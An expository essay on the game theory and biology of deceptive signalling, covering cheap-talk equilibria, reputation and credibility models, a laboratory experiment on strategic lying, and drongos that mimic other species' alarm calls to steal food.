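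Whether a population settles at the balance depends on how behaviour changes over time. Biologists often model this with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds its population's average. If receivers respond to more than 30% of calls, false calling spreads. Once d is above 0.44, receivers who ignore calls do better and become more common. When the response rate drops below 30%, lying no longer benefits senders, d falls, and responding becomes worthwhile again. The population circles the balance point without reaching it or drifting away. Over a full cycle, d averages 0.44 and r averages 0.3, but a biologist who visited once might find much more honesty or much less trust.

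Other assumptions about learning give different results. Wagner compares replicator dynamics, which can represent people copying their more successful peers, with best-response dynamics, in which a few people at a time switch to the current best choice. Under replicator dynamics, employers and workers circle the partly honest state in closed loops, as the animals do, but under best-response dynamics they settle at it. Wagner notes that a small change to the equations could make the loops spiral inwards or outwards.

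Chance also matters in finite populations. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, modelled a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver then guesses the result. The receiver wins by guessing correctly, and otherwise the sender wins. Under replicator dynamics in an infinite population, the shares of senders who lie and receivers who believe them cycle around one half. In simulations of finite populations, where players sometimes copied a more successful player in their own role, the cycling soon ended with all senders using one strategy and all receivers using one. The time this took grew in proportion to population size, whereas the time needed to escape a stable mixture usually grows exponentially with population size.

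The role with less at stake was more likely to win. Players with more to gain or lose switch strategies faster, so their role tends to settle on a single strategy first, which the slower role can then exploit. This result depends on imitation being the only source of change. In each possible final state, one side would do better with a strategy that nobody on that side still uses, so imitation cannot bring it back. A single newcomer or mutant using that strategy could start the cycle again.

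### Bluffing rivals and mixed audiences

The difficulty with distinct roles doesn't arise when animals of the same kind threaten one another. In Magnus Enquist's 1985 game, two animals contest a resource, and each knows only whether it is itself strong or weak. Each shows one of two cost-free signals, then flees, attacks, or waits to see whether the other leaves. Honest animals use one signal if strong and the other if weak. A weak animal can bluff by showing the strong signal, which scares off honest weak rivals but risks an attack from a strong one. The penalty for bluffing therefore comes from the receiver's response. The gain from bluffing shrinks as bluffers spread, because fewer honest weak animals are left to scare.

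Számadó (2017) argues in *When honesty and cheating pay off* that this can maintain a lasting mixture of honesty and bluffing. A fixed share of weak animals may always bluff, or each may bluff some of the time. Helgesen and colleagues had disputed this, reporting that no such mixture evolved in their simulations. When Számadó reran the game with their payoffs and larger set of strategies, bluffing became less common but didn't disappear. The starting population and the range of costs and rewards mattered most. Most populations that started with a random assortment of 36 strategies ended with no signalling. Honest signalling and mixtures with bluffing were both much more common when populations started with eight strategies chosen from an earlier model. But in the range of costs that Helgesen and colleagues had used, signalling rarely evolved from either starting population.

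Számadó defends the narrower start by arguing that signals evolve from cues that already carry some information, such as the first movements of an attack, rather than from random behaviour. This seems reasonable, and random starts reduced honest signalling at least as much as bluffing, so they don't count against deception in particular. But the narrower start means that the model explains how bluffing persists better than how signalling began.

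Another explanation is that a signal often reaches more than one kind of listener. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models listeners with different payoffs, and has both senders and listeners keep adjusting to whatever currently benefits them. A sender can then gain from being partly dishonest because different listeners respond differently to the same signal, and the listeners don't stop believing it.

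The New York Times (2006) described how occasional deception might persist in frogs. A male's call attracts females, but it also attracts rival males that try to intercept them. The caller usually courts whoever arrives but sometimes attacks, which drives off the rivals. Females occasionally suffer for answering a call, but they still do better by trusting it than by ignoring it.

The alarm example is much simpler than Rowell's model, but it can show part of the effect. Suppose a fifth of the receivers are young animals, for which escaping a predator is worth 6 instead of 4. Their threshold is 0.67, so at d = 0.44 they flee from every call. Callers are still indifferent about lying when 30% of all receivers respond, so adults respond to only one call in eight. The adults gain nothing from the signal, but the young still gain 0.2 per moment. When receivers differ, lying can therefore stop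 increasing while some of them still benefit, whereas identical receivers would all end up gaining nothing. Reeve told the newspaper that the original model still needed detailed experimental tests.

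## When do conflicting interests leave only babbling?

In the alarm example, receivers stop responding when calls cost nothing (k = 0) and callers can lie whenever there is no predator. This result is general. Suppose receivers flee more often after a call than after silence, and every caller wants them to flee whether or not there is a predator. Then every caller calls in every state, because calling costs nothing and makes receivers more likely to flee. But a constant call carries no information, so receivers have no reason to flee more often when they hear it. In equilibrium, receivers must therefore respond the same way to every message that senders use.

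The argument needs only that every type of sender wants the same response. Sobel's 2007 lecture notes on cheap talk apply it to job applicants and to sellers describing the quality of their products. An applicant wants the job whether able or not, and a seller wants the sale whether the product is good or bad. Sally, the applicant who told Rayco the truth about her ability, was believable only because she would have been unhappy in the wrong job. If she wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability, Rayco would learn nothing from her, even if she were honest.

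*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) applies the argument to two groups that may go to war. A member of each group simultaneously chooses peace or conflict. Mutual peace gives each player a payoff of 1, and mutual conflict gives 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent gives g, which is less than 1, and the peaceful player loses ℓ. Some groups are "bad" and always attack. Normal groups prefer peace if they trust the other side enough. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, a normal player should choose peace only if the opponent is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

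Before they act, one of the two can send a free message, either dovish or hawkish. A normal sender who plans to keep the peace wants a peaceful receiver because a hostile one would attack. A bad sender also wants a peaceful receiver, because attacking one has a payoff of 0.5 and attacking a hostile one has a payoff of 0. The same goes for a normal sender who remembers an attack and plans to strike first. All of them would send whichever message made the receiver more peaceful, so every equilibrium is babbling. A sender who sincerely wants peace does no better than if there were no messages.

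### Small differences between senders

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then give the dovish message a tiny cost, which is lowest for a normal sender with peaceful memories, higher for a normal sender who remembers an attack, and at least as high for a bad sender. In their solution, only normal senders with peaceful memories send the message, and receivers choose peace just rarely enough that the others gain nothing by copying. They choose peace at a rate equal to the copier's cost divided by its expected gain, much like k/G in the alarm example. If the cost is 0.01, g is 0.5 and half of all receivers are normal, normal receivers choose peace after 4% of dovish messages.

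Their proof has a gap. When receivers choose peace so rarely, even a normal sender does best to attack after sending a dovish message, and a receiver who expects an attack will not choose peace at all. The alarm example avoids this problem because a predator is present or absent regardless of what the caller does next.

The partly honest equilibria of the job-market and Sir Philip Sidney games support the general point better. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues regard these equilibria as a plausible outcome of evolution.

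The impossibility argument also has an exception when a sender is exactly indifferent between messages. Suppose a salesperson earns 10 for selling product A and 8 for selling product B. If customers always buy B when the salesperson recommends it but buy A only four times in five, the salesperson earns 8 on average from either recommendation. The salesperson then loses nothing by recommending whichever product suits the customer.

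Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication*, proves that such equilibria disappear if the sender's preferences are even slightly private. If the commission on A might be 9.9 or 10.1, and only the salesperson knows which, the recommendation will depend on the commission and not on the customer's needs. A little sympathy for the customer can sometimes make honest advice stable again, but Barton finds that it can also hinder honest advice, for example when a broker is selling insurance policies with rising levels of cover.

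### How much bias can cheap talk survive?

Many conflicts of interest are milder than these. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who wants the receiver to overshoot its own best choice by a limited amount. In the standard example, the state t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number a and loses (a − t)², so its best choice is t. The sender loses (a − t − b)², where the constant b is its bias, so it wants the receiver to choose t + b.

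Senders in different states now want different responses, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply. If the bias b is small, a sender whose true state is 0.1 does not want the receiver to think it is 0.9. Informative talk is possible only if b is below 1/4.

With a bias of b = 0.1, senders can convey at most whether the state is above or below 0.3. The dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, so it falls as the bias grows, and senders use the "low" message less often. At b = 1/4 the line reaches zero and only one message is left, so senders convey nothing when lying is free. Kartik's worked example used the same bias but made lying costly, and receivers could work out the true value of every sender below 0.66.

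Babbling is bad for the sender too. With b = 0.3, receivers always choose 0.5, and the sender's average loss is 1/12 + 0.09, or about 0.17. If the sender could not lie, its average loss would be 0.09. But once it knows the state, it would always rather exaggerate a little, and receivers ignore its messages because they know this.

### Communication in random games

Crawford and Sobel's sender is always biased in the same direction, but real conflicts of interest may be less regular. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, covered a wider range of conflicts by generating games at random. Each game has three equally likely states, three signals that are free to send, and three acts. For every combination of state and act, the sender and the receiver each get a payoff drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99.

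The study measured common interest by comparing how the sender and receiver rank three acts in each of three states. Each state has three pairs of acts, so there are nine pairs to compare. Common interest is the share of those pairs on which the sender and receiver agree about which act is better. It is 1 if their rankings match in every state and 0 if they are exactly reversed in every state. There are ten possible levels, and the study used 1,500 games at each.

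A computer then searched each game for an equilibrium with some mutual information between states and acts, which requires the sender to reveal something and the receiver to use it. This is a stricter test than checking whether signals carry information, because the receiver may ignore a truthful sender. With three equally likely states, the mutual information can be at most 1.58 bits.

The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It stayed below 100% even when interests matched perfectly, because in about one game in nine the same act is best for the receiver in every state, so the receiver has no use for signals. A few games with no common interest had informative equilibria. The algorithm may miss some equilibria, so the true share may be higher at any level of common interest.

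Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a simplified example of a game with zero common interest. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Y | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Z | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In one equilibrium, the sender sends signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and each signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver does X after signal 1, and after signal 2 it does Y two-thirds of the time and Z otherwise. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state.

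The equilibrium works because signal 1 is ambiguous. In state 1 the receiver would prefer to do Z, which gives it 6 and the sender nothing. But a third of the time the receiver hears signal 1, the state is 2, where Z gives it nothing. After signal 1, Z is therefore worth 4 to the receiver on average and X is worth 4.67, so it does X, which is nearly the best act for both players in state 1.

This equilibrium is fragile because the receiver can abandon it without lowering its payoff. After signal 2, all three acts give the receiver an average payoff of exactly 2, so it could do X after every signal, and its acts would then carry no information about the state. Similarly, receivers in the alarm example do equally well by ignoring calls or fleeing from them when d = 0.44. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found other games with zero common interest where information is less easily lost.

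Conflict can also be more extreme than opposite rankings. In the table, X in state 1 gives both parties 5, close to the 6 that each could get at best. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that informative equilibria exist when one party's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, receivers could not benefit from listening, because a sender could hold them to their no-signal payoff by choosing signals at random.

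Some games can have informative equilibria even though the sender ranks the acts in much the same order in every state, most often when common interest is at an intermediate level. This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because the strength of the sender's preferences can still vary with the state. Suppose a sender always likes X best and Z least, but likes Y nearly as much as X in some states and nearly as little as Z in others. If one signal brings Y for certain and another brings a gamble between X and Z, the sender will choose the certain Y only in states where it likes Y nearly as much as X, so the receiver can learn something about the state from the signal.

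An equilibrium may exist without any population reaching it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, therefore simulated evolution in a new set of random games, starting each game from 1,000 random populations. The share of runs that ended with communication rose with common interest, and its correlation with the earlier results was 0.999.

When senders and receivers had no common interest, communication lasted in about 2% of runs, but none of these runs settled at an informative equilibrium. Most of them cycled, with senders and receivers taking turns exploiting each other. As soon as receivers learned to use a signal to their own advantage, senders who used it differently did better. Adding mutation to the model eliminated communication from all the runs with no common interest.

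### Can a population leave babbling?

Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, but it may not last. If receivers ignore a signal, senders lose nothing by using it differently, so its use can drift. Whether honest signalling can then start depends partly on whether senders have stopped using some signal.

Suppose the animals in the alarm example have stopped responding to calls, and callers' habits have drifted until nobody calls. A few mutants appear that call only at predators and flee from every call. They lose nothing by listening, since they never hear a false alarm, and they gain 0.4 per moment when another mutant is on watch. Honest calling can therefore spread if it also benefits the callers. But if callers have instead drifted towards calling at random half the time, a listener loses 0.25 per moment by fleeing from their calls. Listening is then worthwhile only if at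 least 38% of callers are already honest.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called the first kind of escape the "secret handshake". Suppose two animals each choose between two feeding sites. They get 1 each if both go to the poor site, 2 each if both go to the rich one, and nothing if they separate. A population that always goes to the poor site can be stable, because a lone animal at the rich site gets nothing. Mutants with a new signal that doesn't itself lower their payoff can recognise each other and go to the rich site together, while still going to the poor site with everyone else. They get 1 with non-mutants, the same as non-mutants get, and 2 with each other, so they take over.

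*Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Schlag, 1993) explains why mutants can often find a signal to use. Selection does not act on responses to a message that nobody sends, so those responses can drift until they happen to suit a mutant that sends it. This argument requires an unused message. Schlag gives a game with three strategies in which a population can use every available message and remain stuck below the best payoff, however many messages there are. A mutant in that population can't send a distinctive signal, and it can't coordinate with some animals without doing worse against others.

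Mutation can also move a population out of babbling. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms reports calculations by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger for games of pure common interest with two states. If senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, babbling is unstable unless one state has a probability above about 0.78, in which case populations near babbling return to it. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, babbling is unstable whatever the probabilities of the states.

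These calculations assume that mistakes are equally harmful in both states. In the alarm example, missing a predator does four times as much harm as fleeing needlessly. A predator is absent 90% of the time, which is above the limit, but adjusting for harm gives safety an effective weight of 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.69. That is below the limit, so a population of callers and receivers with the same interests would move away from babbling.

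Babbling can also become unstable when animals tend to meet their own type. When one state has a probability of 0.8 and there is no mutation, Skyrms finds that even the babbling population that best resists invasion becomes unstable once about 45% of encounters are guaranteed to be between animals of the same type and the rest are random. Relatives living close together might approach that level.

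People rarely start with meaningless signals, which makes babbling less likely. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) study cheap talk in which a higher message can never mean a lower state. Under a standard condition, players who keep switching to their best response reach a single equilibrium, which is informative if the sender's bias allows any informative equilibrium.

None of these escapes lasts if senders still gain by lying. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* applies Robson's idea to a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Mutants who cooperate only with those who give the handshake can invade a population of cheats, but a second wave of mutants can then invade by giving the handshake and cheating anyway. A new alarm call would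 fail in the same way if callers lost nothing by giving it and gained by lying whenever there was no danger. Callers who wanted the others' food would start giving it falsely, and receivers would end up ignoring it as they had ignored the old one.

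## How does a sender lose credibility over repeated dealings, and can it be regained?

If messages are free and a sender would gain by lying in every state, receivers have no reason to believe a one-off message. They may have a reason if they deal with the same sender again and find out after each message whether it was true. The sender then has a reputation to protect, because a lie that benefits it today may reduce its influence later.

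Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who wants the receiver to choose well, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to choose badly. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the receiver can only judge the sender by how accurate it has been in the past. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, then lie when the decision is important.

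### When does an enemy lie?

Suppose a sender and a receiver interact for two rounds. In each round, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the receiver hears a message and names a number between 0 and 1. The receiver does best by naming the probability that the state is 1. Eighty percent of senders are friends, who always tell the truth. The rest are enemies, who gain the square of the distance between the receiver's number and the true state. All gains and losses are x times as large in the second round.

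In the second round, an enemy has no reason to protect its reputation, so it lies. A receiver who still thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a friend names a number 0.2 away from the message. Because the message is a lie, that number is 0.8 away from the truth, and the enemy gains 0.8² × x, or 0.64x. If the enemy had already lied in the first round, the receiver would know it was an enemy, ignore the message and name 0.5, and the enemy would gain 0.25x.

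Suppose the receiver expects the truth from everyone in the first round. An enemy that lies in that round gains 1 at once and 0.25x later, while one that tells the truth gains nothing at once and 0.64x later. Telling the truth is better for the enemy if x is above 2.56. At x = 5, it gains 3.2 by telling the truth and 2.25 by lying.

When x = 1, about five enemies in six lie in the first round, so an accurate first message raises the probability of a friend from 80% to 96%. When x = 5, every enemy tells the truth in the first round, so the probability stays at 80%. Accuracy builds trust only if some enemies would have lied by then. Enemies' early honesty also hurts friends, because in the important round the receiver still allows for a lie and stops 0.2 short of a friend's true message.

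Receivers do better if enemies reveal themselves while little is at stake. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that when the potential conflict is large, the stakes start small and rise over time.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) retells the story of a waiter named Vincent. At a large table, he would advise the first customer against their chosen dish and suggest a cheaper one. The party then trusted him when he recommended an expensive wine.

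### When friends make mistakes

If friends never err, one wrong message proves that the sender is an enemy, and nothing it does later can change that. But real friends do err. Suppose a friend is wrong 5% of the time and an enemy 50%. The odds that the sender is a friend are the probability that it is a friend divided by the probability that it is an enemy. By Bayes' rule, a wrong message divides these odds by 10 (0.5/0.05), and a right message multiplies them by 1.9 (0.95/0.5).

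Starting from a 90% chance of a friend, one error and its repair look like this:

| Sender's record | Odds of a friend | Probability of a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 9 | 90% |
| One wrong message | 0.9 | 47% |
| Then one right | 1.7 | 63% |
| Then two right | 3.2 | 76% |
| Then three right | 6.2 | 86% |
| Then four right | 11.7 | 92% |

A sender needs four correct messages to regain the credibility lost through one error, whatever the starting odds. This holds for a colleague or an AI adviser, provided the receiver can check the messages.

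Over a long record, receivers will recognise a friend, who averages nineteen correct messages for each error. But 40% of friends make at least one error in their first ten messages, and the message after an error may be an important one. Just after the error in the table, the receiver expects the next message to be right 71% of the time, although a friend's messages are right 95% of the time. A receiver who stops dealing with the sender after one error also never sees the four correct messages that would have restored the sender's credibility.

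Enemies can pass off occasional lies as honest errors. If receivers go on using these figures, an enemy that follows every lie with four true messages regains the credibility it lost, so it can mislead them one time in five indefinitely. Receivers who worked this out would expect fewer lies from enemies, but an error would then be weaker evidence that the sender is an enemy. If enemies were wrong only 10% of the time, a wrong message would halve the odds that the sender is a friend and a correct one would raise them by less than 6%, so it would take thirteen correct messages to make up for one error.

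Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to show that a dishonest insider can manipulate share prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure of the dishonesty, because inside information is imperfect. In a laboratory experiment on financial markets, Villeval and a co-author found that people who cared about their reputation switched from lies that others could detect to lies they could deny.

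Deliberate liars can also regain credibility if even the most scrupulous senders sometimes lie. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, senders differ in how much they dislike lying, and each new receiver sees the sender's whole record. If the most scrupulous type never lied, a single lie would prove that the sender was not that type. Pei constructs equilibria in which that type sometimes lies, so the others can exploit a good reputation, rebuild it with a run of true messages and exploit it again.

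### Honest advisers who hold back

An honest adviser can lose credibility even by being right. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who shares the listener's interests but whom the listener thinks might be biased. Suppose an investor asks whether to buy a risky share. A good adviser judges it correctly 90% of the time and reports that judgment honestly, while a bad one has shares to sell and always says "buy". If the adviser says "buy" and the share does well, the odds that the adviser is good are multiplied by 0.9, because a good adviser would have said "buy" 90% of the time and a bad one always would. If the share does badly, the odds are divided by 10. Advice not to buy proves that the adviser is good, because a bad one never gives it.

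A good adviser who wants the investor to listen next year therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" even when the share looks promising. The more good advisers do this, the more saying "buy" damages a reputation, so bad advisers say it less too. Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about the future, only babbling is left. The adviser in this model wants a good reputation only in order to give useful advice later. The investor's attention to reputation still does some good, since it restrains bad advisers and helps to identify them, and Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

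People do ration their advice in this way. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment on joint ventures in which a leader knew more about the likely returns than the followers and often gained more than the followers if everyone invested. Leaders sometimes protected their credibility by not recommending investments that might have been profitable.

### An experiment with one important round

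Ettinger and Jehiel tested a version of Sobel's game on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. Each sender and receiver played twenty rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. As in the two-round example, the receiver named a number between 0 and 1 and then learned the true state. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the truth. Receivers knew these proportions and that human senders lied about half the time, but in the main version they didn't know what the senders earned.

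One tactic in the experiment was to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. In the game's only equilibrium, human senders use this tactic 14% of the time and earn no more from it than from lying earlier. In the experiment, they used it 28% of the time. It earned them an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the tactic of sending four true messages and then a lie should be rarer. If its users outnumbered the truthful computers, a receiver who had heard four true messages would do better to bet against the fifth, and the liars would then do better to tell the truth. Yet in the experiment 22% of senders used the tactic, and only 20% were truthful computers.

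Receivers made this possible by trusting at the wrong time. In equilibrium, a receiver who has heard no lie names a number 0.08 away from the message in the fourth round and 0.35 away in the fifth. Actual receivers were about 0.29 away in both. Of those who heard four true messages, 57% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% followed the message less closely in the fifth round than in the fourth. The trusting group earned 615 points over the first five rounds, and the cautious group earned 695. A receiver who ignored every message and always named 0.5 would have earned 675, 60 points more than the trusting group.

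Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that most receivers applied the 50% lying rate to every round. On that assumption, each true message doubles the odds that the sender is a computer. The odds start at one to four and reach four to one after four true messages. Receivers who reason this way update correctly from their assumption, but they overlook the possibility that human senders choose when to lie.

Their model has three quarters of players reasoning this way and one quarter reasoning fully. They chose one quarter to match how often senders used the tactic, so that match doesn't test the model, but the same figure also fits the share of cautious receivers. When they halved the number of computers, use of the tactic should have fallen to 7.5% in equilibrium, but it stayed at 25%. Doubling the weight of the fifth round should have made the tactic more common, but its use fell to 19%. Neither theory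 explains why only 5% of senders used the tactic in the version that ended after the fifth round.

Receivers learned to be cautious mainly by falling for the tactic. In the last two of the five games, 30% of those who had met it before turned cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers knew what senders earned, the figures were 60% and 17%, and after two games the tactic no longer earned senders more than the others did. The main version of the experiment required human senders to lie in nine to eleven rounds, so it mostly tested when people lie. But the 2016 version of the paper reports that in sessions without that rule, senders lied nearly as much and used the tactic just as often.

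### Liars whom receivers never identify

In all these games the receiver learns the truth after each message. Without that feedback, even an endless record of messages may not show whether a sender is honest. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) study a sender who sees many pieces of evidence about one question and reports on each. Each piece is 75% likely to point to the right answer, and receivers act only after hearing all the reports.

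Suppose a financial adviser reports on a company that may be sound or unsound. An honest adviser passes on each piece of evidence, while a malevolent one, who wants to trade against the client, reverses it. Of the first thousand reports, about three quarters are favourable. Either the company is sound and the adviser is honest, or the company is unsound and the adviser is reversing the evidence. Both cases would produce the same stream of reports, so another thousand won't show the client which is true.

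The client's belief then depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose the client thought the adviser 80% likely to be honest and the company 10% likely to be sound. The prior probability of an honest adviser and a sound company is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and that of a dishonest adviser and an unsound company is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Only these two cases fit the reports, so the probability that the company is sound is now 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The adviser is honest only in the first case, so the probability that the adviser is honest has also fallen to 31%, from 80%. An honest adviser with surprising news thus loses more than half of the client's trust and can't regain it by reporting more.

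A liar who wants people to believe one particular thing can copy the reports an honest person would give if it were true. For example, a doctor paid by a drug company can ignore the studies and call three quarters of them favourable at random, as an honest doctor would if the drug worked. Patients who hear mostly unfavourable reports can be sure that the doctor is honest, but mostly favourable reports leave them in doubt.

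Cheng and Hsiaw call these strategies doublespeak. Such equilibria exist when receivers are unsure whether the sender is good, meaning that the sender wants them to act on the truth. Receivers who know the sender is good can learn the truth completely, but if they know the sender isn't, only babbling is possible. Because long-run beliefs depend on initial ones, two rational people can hear the same endless stream of messages and disagree permanently. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that receivers can do worse than under babbling if the sender is sufficiently likely to be bad, because their initial trust may be misplaced.

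Letting receivers pay to check the facts does not remove doublespeak, because too few do so to change how senders behave. A sender's concern for reputation can remove doublespeak, but in some cases babbling takes its place.

### Is permanent disbelief a credible threat?

Receivers who find out about lies can deter them by believing a sender until its first lie and never again. In the alarm example, suppose calls are free (k = 0) and the same caller and receivers meet repeatedly. An honest caller gains 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per moment from true alarms, while a false alarm gains the caller 1, but only once. If a lie ends all future gains, the caller stays honest as long as it expects at least five more moments with these receivers.

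After a lie, receivers who ignore the caller lose 0.4 per moment and the caller loses 0.2, so both would do better to start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but doesn't want to carry out the threat. If the caller expects forgiveness, the threat of being ignored doesn't deter it from lying.

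Researchers have asked how much honesty is possible in equilibria that the two sides would never want to renegotiate. They use a definition by Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, under which no point in the relationship may be worse for both sides than another point in the same equilibrium. Since punishment hurts the sender, it must leave the receivers at least as well off as forgiving would.

Suppose receivers normally flee from every alarm and gain 0.4 per moment. To punish a lie, they could flee from only a share r of alarms while the caller made amends by calling honestly. They would then gain only 0.4r, so any punishment (r below 1) would leave them worse off, and they would rather forgive.

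Receivers can get round this by giving the caller a share of the benefit in normal times. Suppose they knowingly leave it their food in a fraction φ of safe moments. Their normal gain falls to 0.4 − 0.9φ and the caller's rises to 0.2 + 0.9φ. Receivers are willing to punish if 0.4r is at least 0.4 − 0.9φ. A caller that defied the punishment by calling all the time would get 0.1 × 2r + 0.9r = 1.1r, which must be less than 0.2 + 0.9φ. Both conditions hold only if φ is above 0.27. Receivers can therefore keep at most 0.16 of the 0.4 per moment that an honest caller makes possible, however patient both sides are.

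Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that receivers fall short of their best payoff whenever they have a different best act in each state and there is some conflict of interest. The best outcomes are compromises, such as the sender telling the truth and the receiver partly doing what the sender wants, or the sender distorting the truth slightly and the receiver going along with it. In the model where a sender wants the receiver to overshoot by a fixed amount (the bias), a larger bias makes the compromise worse for the receiver, but never as bad as babbling. The proof assumes that each side can observe the other's full strategy, though the main result still holds if they see only states, messages and acts.

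The students in Paris came close to carrying out the threat to ignore a sender who lied. After a single lie, receivers named a number that was on average 0.475 away from the message, close to the 0.5 expected from someone who ignores it. But one player's gain in that game was the other's loss, so the two could not both benefit from restoring trust.

### Who pays for a lie?

A receiver can punish a liar only by knowing whose message it is. Some animals do keep track of individual callers, but where receivers can't, all senders share one reputation. Take again the ten animals that share the watch equally, where a cheat calls in every safe moment of its own turn, but let calls be free and the number of cheats vary. If receivers know the callers, they ignore the cheats and flee only from the others' calls. If they don't, they must flee from all calls or none:

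| Cheats among the ten | Group's false-alarm rate | Receivers' gain per moment, callers known | Receivers' gain per moment, callers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

When receivers can tell callers apart, a cheat gains nothing, and each honest caller gets 0.2 per moment on watch, however many cheats there are. When they can't, a cheat gets 1.1 and an honest caller 0.2, so a caller does better by cheating as long as fewer than four others cheat. A fifth cheat pushes the false-alarm rate past 0.44, the threshold above which receivers ignore everyone. Callers who foresaw this would stop at four cheats, but by then receivers have lost nine tenths of the signal's value. An honest caller can't restore credibility with a run of accurate calls, because receivers credit those calls to the whole group.

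Individual reputation protects honest senders only as long as liars can't escape a bad reputation. A cheat that moves to another group, or a seller who trades under a new name, starts again with whatever credibility receivers give to strangers. Receivers then trust honest strangers less because of past lies by such senders.

Experimental economists, unlike psychologists, forbid researchers to deceive participants because they worry that people deceived in one laboratory may stop believing the instructions in others. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) tested this worry by misleading some participants in one study, telling them so afterwards, and comparing them with others in a later study. The deception affected which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played, which gives the economists' rule some support.

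## Do animals learn to ignore deceptive signals?

If receivers discount signals that are often false, animals that hear many false alarms should flee less often when they hear a call, and honest callers should be worse off as a result. Biologists have often tested the first prediction, mostly by playing recorded calls to wild animals. The second is harder to test because researchers must find a true warning that listeners ignored and measure what the caller lost as a result.

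### Drongos that change their call

The fork-tailed drongo, which steals food from meerkats by giving false alarms, has a way to avoid having its calls discounted. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, followed 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The drongos spent over a quarter of their time with other species, including meerkats and pied babblers, and gave true alarms when a predator approached. These alarms let babblers and meerkats spend less time on watch and more time feeding. Drongos sometimes gave a false alarm when a babbler or meerkat had found something large to eat, and theft brought in 23% of their food by weight.

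Drongos attempted 688 thefts in 847.5 hours of observation. They use 51 types of call in their false alarms, including six of their own and 45 copied from other species' alarms. A single drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls.

To see what the copies add, the researchers gave food to 20 babblers and played four drongo calls to each bird, 20 minutes apart. The calls were a territorial call for comparison, the drongo's own alarm, its copy of a starling's alarm and its copy of a babbler's alarm. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after either copy than after the drongo's own alarm. They responded no more strongly to the copied babbler alarm than to the copied starling alarm.

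In a second experiment, 22 babblers each heard three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. When all three were the same type, the birds returned to their food sooner after the third than after the first. When the third was a different type, they stayed away as long as they had after the first. This happened whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the copied starling alarm or the reverse.

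Wild drongos make the same change. In 151 observed repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos switched to a different alarm 74% of the time. They were more likely to switch if their last attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that switched were also more likely to get the food than those that repeated the call, but this comparison rests on only 60 attempts and the difference was barely significant.

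Switching calls works because babblers apparently learn about each sound separately, so distrust of one call does not spread to another. In the alarm example, receivers do better to flee as long as there are fewer than four false alarms for every true one. If a drongo gives 10 true alarms and 60 false ones, all in its own call, the ratio is six to one and the receivers should ignore it. Now suppose it gives 30 of those false alarms in a starling's call instead, and real starlings nearby give 10 true alarms. Each call then has three false alarms for every true one, so the receivers should flee when they hear either.

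The drongo needs the starlings' honest calls for this. If it divided its alarms equally between two calls of its own, each would still have six false alarms for every true one. Receivers would hear each call half as often and so take longer to learn this, but they would end up ignoring both.

In the same example, a real starling's alarm goes from certain evidence of a predator to a one-in-four chance of one. The receivers lose a reliable warning, but the starlings may not be harmed, since they presumably call for other starlings. Flower and colleagues did not test whether babblers trust real starlings less where drongos copy them. They suggest that the tactic may have limits because victims may eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire. A species that could recognise individual drongos could also judge each one by its record across all its calls.

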